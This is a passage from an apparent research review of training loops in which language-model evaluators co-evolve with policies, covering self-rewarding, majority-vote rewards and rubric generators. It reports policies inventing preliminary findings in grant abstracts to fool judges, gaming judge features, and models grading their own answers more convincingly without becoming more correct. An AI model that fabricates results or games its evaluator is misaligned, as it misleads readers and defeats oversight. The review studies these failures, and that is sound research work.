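| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The human result is limited evidence of improvement, because the policy already fooled the experts 44% of the time before training and RAL's 55% has a margin of nine points either way. The result with model judges is much stronger, though the policy fooled them only 35% of the time, so it had not fully matched the references. Oddly, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model fooled experts more often than the leading models did, possibly because the experts were reacting to a polished style more than to the science.

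Many of the trained policy's abstracts read well because they describe preliminary findings. The policy had only a title to work from, and it invented the findings in both of the following examples. One abstract reports that the applicants' nanomedicine had already treated kidney injury in mice better than the most advanced drug in development. Another reports the discovery of a protein that young blood stem cells need. Each abstract fooled all five model judges and most of the human experts who saw it.

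The objective rewards the policy for inventing findings. Suppose that 80% of real abstracts mention preliminary findings and an honest policy never does. The best judge using only this feature would give abstracts with findings a score of 1 and those without $0.2/1.2$, or about 0.17. The policy would gain by inventing findings until 80% of its abstracts had them. A larger judge might detect findings that contradict known science, but it cannot determine from a title whether anyone ran the experiment. So the judge learns to reject only implausible falsehoods, as the believability evaluator does.

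The policy followed its prompt, which called for a plausible abstract rather than a true one. The Edison researchers suggest that future work give both models a project's actual results. The judge could then check each abstract's claims against those results. Real abstracts presumably describe the results accurately, so invented findings would mark an abstract as generated.

### Swings in judge accuracy and the lack of repeated runs

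During the grant training, the judge's accuracy on the policy's current abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered in a sawtooth pattern. The policy probably learns to produce a feature that the judge associates with real abstracts, so rewards rise and accuracy falls. The judge would then learn to discount that feature, and its accuracy would recover until the policy learned to exploit another one.

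This sawtooth could be progress or just a cycle. The judge's accuracy on replayed abstracts stayed high throughout, which suggests that old tricks did not start working again, at least those from the 500 updates the buffer covers. Independent model judges were also fooled more often as training went on, though not steadily. The update gate may produce some of the sawtooth by itself, because it pauses the judge's updates when accuracy is high and lets the policy catch up. In RARO's poetry experiments, which have no gate, the rewards also swung back and forth while quality gradually improved.

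If training keeps oscillating, the result may depend on the starting seed as well as the stopping point, but none of the papers on RAL, RARO, GAD and R-AIRL reports repeated runs from different seeds. Any margins of error they give describe how one trained policy's score would vary with the choice of test questions, not how much a policy trained from another seed would differ.

The closest experiment to a repeated run is Cai and colleagues' test of different rewards for ties. Five settings on DeepMath ended with validation accuracy between 40.2% and 42.0%, so small changes to the game did not make the result much worse. In multiplication, two policies that are almost always right must give almost the same answers, so similar accuracy at that level would nearly prove that the runs had learned the same policy. But two grant-writing policies could fool judges equally often while inventing quite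 different kinds of findings, and their judges could disagree about abstracts that neither policy writes.

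## Evaluators that learn from the policy's outputs, in experiments and at scale

RAL and GAD gave their judges reference answers throughout training. Many other loops use no references after the start. Their evaluator learns mainly from the policy's outputs, or one model serves as both policy and evaluator. These loops often improve at first and then stall or collapse. The ones that do well tend to have some external anchor, even when their developers describe them as free of outside supervision.

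### Models that grade their own answers

Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers and good grading. In each later round, the model writes several answers to every prompt and grades them itself. It then trains on each prompt's highest- and lowest-graded answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-graded answer more likely relative to the lower-graded one without a separate reward model.

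The two answers in each pair soon become hard to tell apart. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the scheme on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. Over four rounds, the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. Each DPO update is proportional to

$$(1-\sigma(\hat r))\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

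where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the model learns the preference. Wang and colleagues proved that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. As the representations converge, the updates fade away. The loop then approaches a fixed point, but only because it has run out of contrast. Two equally poor answers would stop it just as well as two equally good ones.

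Their remedy takes the rejected answer from the initial model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current one's. A temporary model, trained one step ahead, supplies better candidates for the chosen answer. After two rounds, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with a language model as judge, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with similar computation. The older answers give the model worse examples to train against, but it still selects both the chosen and rejected answers by its own grades. If the initial model's worst summaries were clumsy more often than false, training on the pairs would mostly teach the model to write more smoothly.

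### Rewards from agreement

When a question has one short answer, a model can reward itself without grading its answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter math model write 32 answers to each problem and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on held-out problems was roughly double its starting accuracy and about as high as when it was trained with the true answers.

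The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens followed by much the same final answer, whatever the problem. One of the other two sets also led to a collapse when training continued for more than two passes through the data, so the success with that set depended partly on when the researchers stopped.

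This can happen because any policy that always gives the same answer to the same problem earns the maximum reward. Even if each DAPO problem had only two possible answers, there would be $2^{17398}$ such policies, and just one of them would be right every time. They also include the policy that gives one answer to every problem, which is much easier to learn than the correct one. In Fu and colleagues' idealized analysis of self-rewarding, the policy converges to its most likely answer on each prompt separately, so accuracy levels off instead of collapsing. But a neural network shares parameters across prompts, so making an answer more likely on one problem can make it more likely on others.

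Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of labeled problems to detect when accuracy has peaked. This works, but it reintroduces true answers, which the developers then use to choose which policy to keep.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, tested which reward errors harm training most. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems with correct rewards and then added errors of their choosing. More errors slowed training and eventually made it collapse. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers was worse than failing to reward right ones.

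Agreement rewards tend to produce the worse kind. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which nine share one wrong result, four are right, and three are wrong in different ways. The majority rule rewards the nine and not the four, so it misjudges 13 of the 16 answers, an average error of 0.81. Rewarding each answer by its share of the 16 reduces the average error to 0.52. Under either rule, training makes the model more confident in the shared wrong result, which increases the error on the nine.

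Tan and colleagues then compared several rewards on the DAPO problems. The table gives averages over six math benchmarks:

| Reward during training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own verdict | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of answers that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Match with the majority | 33.0% | 47.1% |
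| Two policies pooled | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Checker | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The last column is more worrying. The majority reward raised average accuracy, but the trained model solved fewer problems at least once than the starting model did, a drop that only the checker avoided. After training, the model gave its most common answers more often and stopped giving some right answers that it used to give occasionally.

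Tan and colleagues developed the pooled method. Two policies answer each question, and the reward depends on their combined answers, so neither policy's confidence alone determines it. The method also trains on fewer of the majority's answers when the pool is divided. It came within 1.4 points of the checker without using any labels. But it has no information about which answer is true, so a mistake that both policies make confidently would earn a high reward.

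### Convincing wrong answers

Asking the model for a verdict on each answer was by far the worst method in that comparison. A plausible reason, given by Zhou (2026) in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, is that a judge shown a proposed answer without the correct one tends to assess whether the proposed answer looks right.

In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy near 20%. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, judged them, and trained with DPO to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. Zhou measured accuracy by comparing the model's final answers on separate test problems with the correct answers, which the model never saw while answering or judging. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from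 72% to 94%, while accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%. Three random seeds gave nearly the same result.

The gap between the pass rate $p$ and the accuracy $a$ is

$$p-a=(1-a)f-a\,m$$

where $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap can never exceed $1-a$. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and training widened the gap from about 51 points to 74. When the same model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% and the gap only 9 points. So the danger is greatest when the policy is usually wrong, which is also when developers most need a reliable evaluator.

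The flat accuracy is weaker evidence than the rise in the pass rate, because accuracy rose by only about three points even when Zhou rewarded correct answers directly. A training run this short could hardly have taught the model much under any reward.

Judges that had no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers after it. A Llama judge accepted 48% of wrong answers before training and 57% after, a Gemma judge 76% and 92%, and a larger Qwen judge 57% and 77%. Zhou then trained the policy against a panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge outside the panel accepted them even more often. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles had a similar weakness, since averaging could not remove a bias toward lists that every member shared.

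Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison fixed the problem. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could still see the proposed answer, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. Zhou also had the judge solve each problem without seeing the proposed answer and used agreement between the two answers as the training reward. The judge then accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers.

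However, this judge was close to a real checker, since it solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, which was the same model in a restrictive format, solved about 20%. In a programming test, Zhou let judges pick from 16 candidate programs and measured how far their approval exceeded the true pass rate. Having the judge write its own solution first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge whose solutions were mostly wrong. The remedy requires an evaluator that can do the task and an answer that can be compared exactly, which summaries don't have.

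Zhou's replication with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, which again served as both policy and judge, matters most for the question of endpoints. Zhou ran it with five random seeds. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. The model, questions and settings were the same in every run, so the difference came from chance in sampling and training.

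Five runs of two rounds each don't establish two separate fixed points. The two unaffected runs might have inflated later, and with so few runs, the true share of runs that inflate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But a researcher who had done only one of those two runs would have found nothing wrong with the method.

### Learning from newer and older answers

Some loops do better because the evaluator gets information that the policy cannot easily distort. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a separate reward model. After each policy update, they create new training data for it by labeling the new policy's answer to a prompt as better than the old policy's.

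An oversight league would treat both answers as negatives. With labels based on age, the evaluator learns to reward the policy's latest change, whatever it is. If an update replaced accurate summaries with merely believable ones, the next reward model would learn to score the believable ones higher.

Shi and colleagues guard against this in three ways. They discard a pair if the previous reward model scores the newer answer much lower than the older one, they mix in comparisons labeled by the original reward model, and they start each retraining from that original model. The new labels can still introduce mistakes, but restarting keeps those mistakes from building up in the reward model's parameters.

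Over two updates, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2%. The co-trained reward model's average on RewardBench, which tests whether an evaluator ranks the better of two answers higher, rose from 84.7 to 87.0. The gain came entirely from reasoning questions, where the score rose from 86.4 to 95.7, while changes in the other three categories canceled out. Shi and colleagues suggest that the policy was already strong at reasoning, so its answers there made better training data. They also warn that continuing the rounds without limit may lead to over-optimization.

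*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both policy and evaluator. Each batch mixes math and coding problems that a program can check, sets of answers with a known ranking, and open-ended instructions for which the model scores its own answers. For the ranked sets, the reward is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Four answers form six pairs, so ordering one pair wrongly gives a reward of $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. The first 100 steps leave out the open-ended instructions so that the model learns to grade before it trains on its own scores.

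A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and 16.5 on a hard math competition, compared with 42.2 and 12.1 for one trained against a separate, frozen reward model. When the ranked answers were left out of training, the model scored only 62.4 on RewardBench, compared with 57.2 for the untrained model. With them, it scored about 85 in every mix that Lu and colleagues tested.

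Lu and colleagues attribute their model's RewardBench score of 85.15, above the separate reward model's 83.55, to letting its answering and grading improve together. But that score comes from a training mix without open-ended instructions, so the model never rewarded itself during that run. The result shows that training on checkable problems can improve a grader, but it provides little evidence about self-reward. The starting model also mattered. Training became unstable and collapsed on an ordinary Llama 3.1 model, and they had to switch to a version with extra training on reasoning.

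### Rubrics that change with the policy

Several methods from 2026 split the evaluator into two parts. The first writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular question, and the second applies it. Developers train the first part and freeze the second.

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a single 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write both answers and rubrics, switching between the two every 50 steps. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge applies the rubrics. A rubric gets a higher reward if it leads the judge to score a recent answer above one that the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, so the method assumes, like Mutual-Taught, that newer answers are better. The frozen judge is an anchor, although the paper describes the method as improving without external supervision. A rubric that the judge can't apply sensibly gets little reward, however much the policy has changed.

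The rubrics became more concrete during training. For a math question, the generator learned to put 80% of the weight on one criterion that stated the expected answer, such as a maximum area of 144. The generator receives only the question, so this is close to Zhou's remedy, in which the evaluator commits to an answer before using the policy's. But Zhou's guarantee depends on the evaluator reaching its answer independently, and here the same model writes both the rubric and the answer. If it misunderstands a problem, the rubric may contain the same mistake as the answer and reward it.

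EvoLM's policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks. The best version that trained the rubric generator before the policy averaged 68.3%, and with untrained rubrics from the same model, the average was 67.5%. The one-point lead is hard to interpret because the averages with judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters were 69.3%, 66.5%, 67.1% and 69.0%, which looks more like noise of a point or two than an effect of judge size. A conventional reward model that did far better on RewardBench 2 produced the worst policy, at 59.7%. As in Sarr's toy world, overall accuracy poorly predicted how an evaluator would do under optimization.

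EvoLM trained its policy for 500 steps. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, ran the same kind of alternation for 1,000 and checked how often all the answers to a prompt received identical rewards, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. This happened for 27% to 32% of prompts up to step 800 and for 44% at step 1,000. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8% at step 500 to 61.0% at step 1,000. The loop had not collapsed, but the policy had nearly stopped improving, much as in self-rewarding training once the pairs lost their contrast.

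Chen and colleagues' own method, RACE, retrains the rubric generator when too many groups have high, nearly equal rewards. It collects varied answers that the old rubric failed to separate and rewards new rubrics for separating them in the old rubric's order. They report that it beat fixed alternation on all eight tasks. But if two answers had exactly equal scores, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which one counts as better, and a new rubric earns the full reward for scoring that answer just 0.05 higher. Training could therefore strengthen an arbitrary preference. The good results suggest that this rarely does much harm, perhaps because a pretrained model seldom writes absurd criteria.

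*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) deals with the question of direction openly. In this method, from Tsinghua University and WeChat, the rubric generator sees a set of current answers and writes yes-or-no criteria for them. If a share $\bar v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion earns

$$\bar v(1-\bar v)$$

which is 0.25 if it splits the set in half and 0 if every answer passes. "The summary names its source" and "the summary does not name its source" earn exactly the same. Reversing every verdict would leave this reward unchanged while turning the policy's incentives upside down, so for every solution there is a mirror image that is equally good by this measure.

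To choose between them, the developers add prompts that each have seven ranked answers, and they reward rubrics that reproduce the ranking. These rankings clearly serve as an anchor that selects an endpoint. But training without them still raised the evaluator's average accuracy from about 38% to 56.9%, close to the 58.1% reached with them. Most of the criteria the pretrained generator wrote evidently already favored the better answer, and the frozen verifier applied them as written. Some of the improvement may also come only from breaking ties, which a reward for separating answers encourages. The untrained generator scored 36% on a two-way choice, which is below chance and suggests that ties count as errors.

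After the first round, the developers tested whether the evaluator needs to be updated as the policy changes. A policy trained further with the updated rubric generator improved more on all four writing and chat benchmarks than one trained with the old generator. Training the generator further on the original policy's answers sometimes made it worse. This is good evidence for updating the evaluator at least once, though two rounds are too few to show where the loop would end.

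The methods differ most in what they hold fixed:

| Method | What moves | What stays fixed | Length of the loop | Outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority reward, Shafayat and colleagues | Policy and its votes | Starting model, through a weak KL penalty | Past the peak at 400–600 steps on DAPO | True answers to held-out problems |
| Self-judging, Zhou | One model in both roles | Nothing that bears on correctness | 2 rounds, 5 in one test | Hidden answer check |
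| Temporal self-rewarding, Wang and colleagues | One model in both roles | Initial model's answers as negatives | 2 rounds | Language-model judges and tests with known answers |
| Mutual-Taught, Shi and colleagues | Policy and reward model | Original reward model as the restart point | 2 policy updates, then a second round | GPT-4 as judge, RewardBench |
| URPO, Lu and colleagues | One model in both roles | Ranked answers and checkable problems | 100 warm-up steps, then mixed training | Math answers, GPT-4o as judge, RewardBench |
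| EvoLM, Li and colleagues | One model that writes answers and rubrics | Small judge | 500 policy steps | Twelve benchmarks, mostly with known answers |
| DynamicRubric | Policy and rubric generator | Verifier and ranked answers | 2 rounds | Language-model judges, checkable tasks, user behavior |

Most of these loops are short, so a reported success usually means that the policy was better when the researchers stopped training. Shafayat and colleagues' model would also have counted as a success if they had stopped at step 400.

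### Reports from large-scale training

Companies have trained much larger models with evaluators that change during training. For DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict its score. A verifier could predict the right score while inventing the faults, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real. DeepSeek then used the verifier's scores to train a proof-writing model.

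As the proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof, kept the faults that further checks confirmed, and used the results to label more training data for the verifier. In the last rounds, these automatic labels replaced expert labels. Repetition helps catch faults that the verifier sometimes misses. If it detects a fault 30% of the time, 16 attempts have a 99.7% chance of finding it at least once. Repetition doesn't help with kinds of faults that the verifier never detects. Unlike the source labels in an oversight league, though, these labels record whether a proof is sound.

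Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, compares its own open-ended answers in pairs against written rubrics. Moonshot started this critic on preference data and kept updating it on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment there would carry over to helpfulness or style. URPO offers some small-scale support for this, since adding checkable problems to ranked answers produced a good grader. Checkable problems without ranked answers produced a poor one, which suggests that the ranked answers are still needed.

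WeChat used DynamicRubric to train an 80-billion-parameter model that now answers questions in its search service, with tens of millions of requests a day. Compared with the previous model, it produced statistically significant increases in search volume, time spent and positive user behavior. The developers withhold the sizes of the increases for business reasons. They also refresh the ranked answers over time, so new information about the intended standard keeps entering the loop.

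These user measures come from outside the two models, which is a strength, but they don't measure accuracy. Someone who reads a smooth but false answer may be satisfied with it, and someone who gets a bad answer may search again, which increases search volume.

Such reports can show that a good endpoint is reachable, but they are much less informative about whether training tends to reach it. A company typically describes the run it released, after choosing the data, the stopping point and often the checkpoint. If two earlier runs had ended in inflated scores, as Zhou's Gemma runs did, outsiders would probably never hear of them. The reports also don't describe the other endpoints that the same seed and settings might have led to.

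Selection can cause the same problem without joint training. In Zhou's programming test, no model was trained, and the judge picked the program it rated highest out of 16. Its approval exceeded the true pass rate by 59 points, compared with 20 points for a single program. The chosen programs passed their tests 29% of the time, against 27% for a single program. A public leaderboard with a language-model judge could have a similar effect if developers keep whichever system scores best. If the organizers then tune the judge on the leading systems' outputs, the judge and the systems adapt to each other as in co-training, but more slowly.

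The policy and the evaluator might also converge on reward hacking that doesn't show up in either one's scores. Zhou produced this on a small scale and could detect it only with the hidden check. For large models, I think the strength of the evidence depends on whether an outsider can verify the answers. Better results on math or coding tests with known answers are fairly good evidence against hidden hacking on those tasks. For open-ended writing, most of the evidence comes from language-model judges, and Zhou found that judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

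A developer could test for it by hiding some checkable tasks from both models and repeating the training with several seeds, as Zhou did with Gemma, but each repetition would be very expensive at the largest scale.
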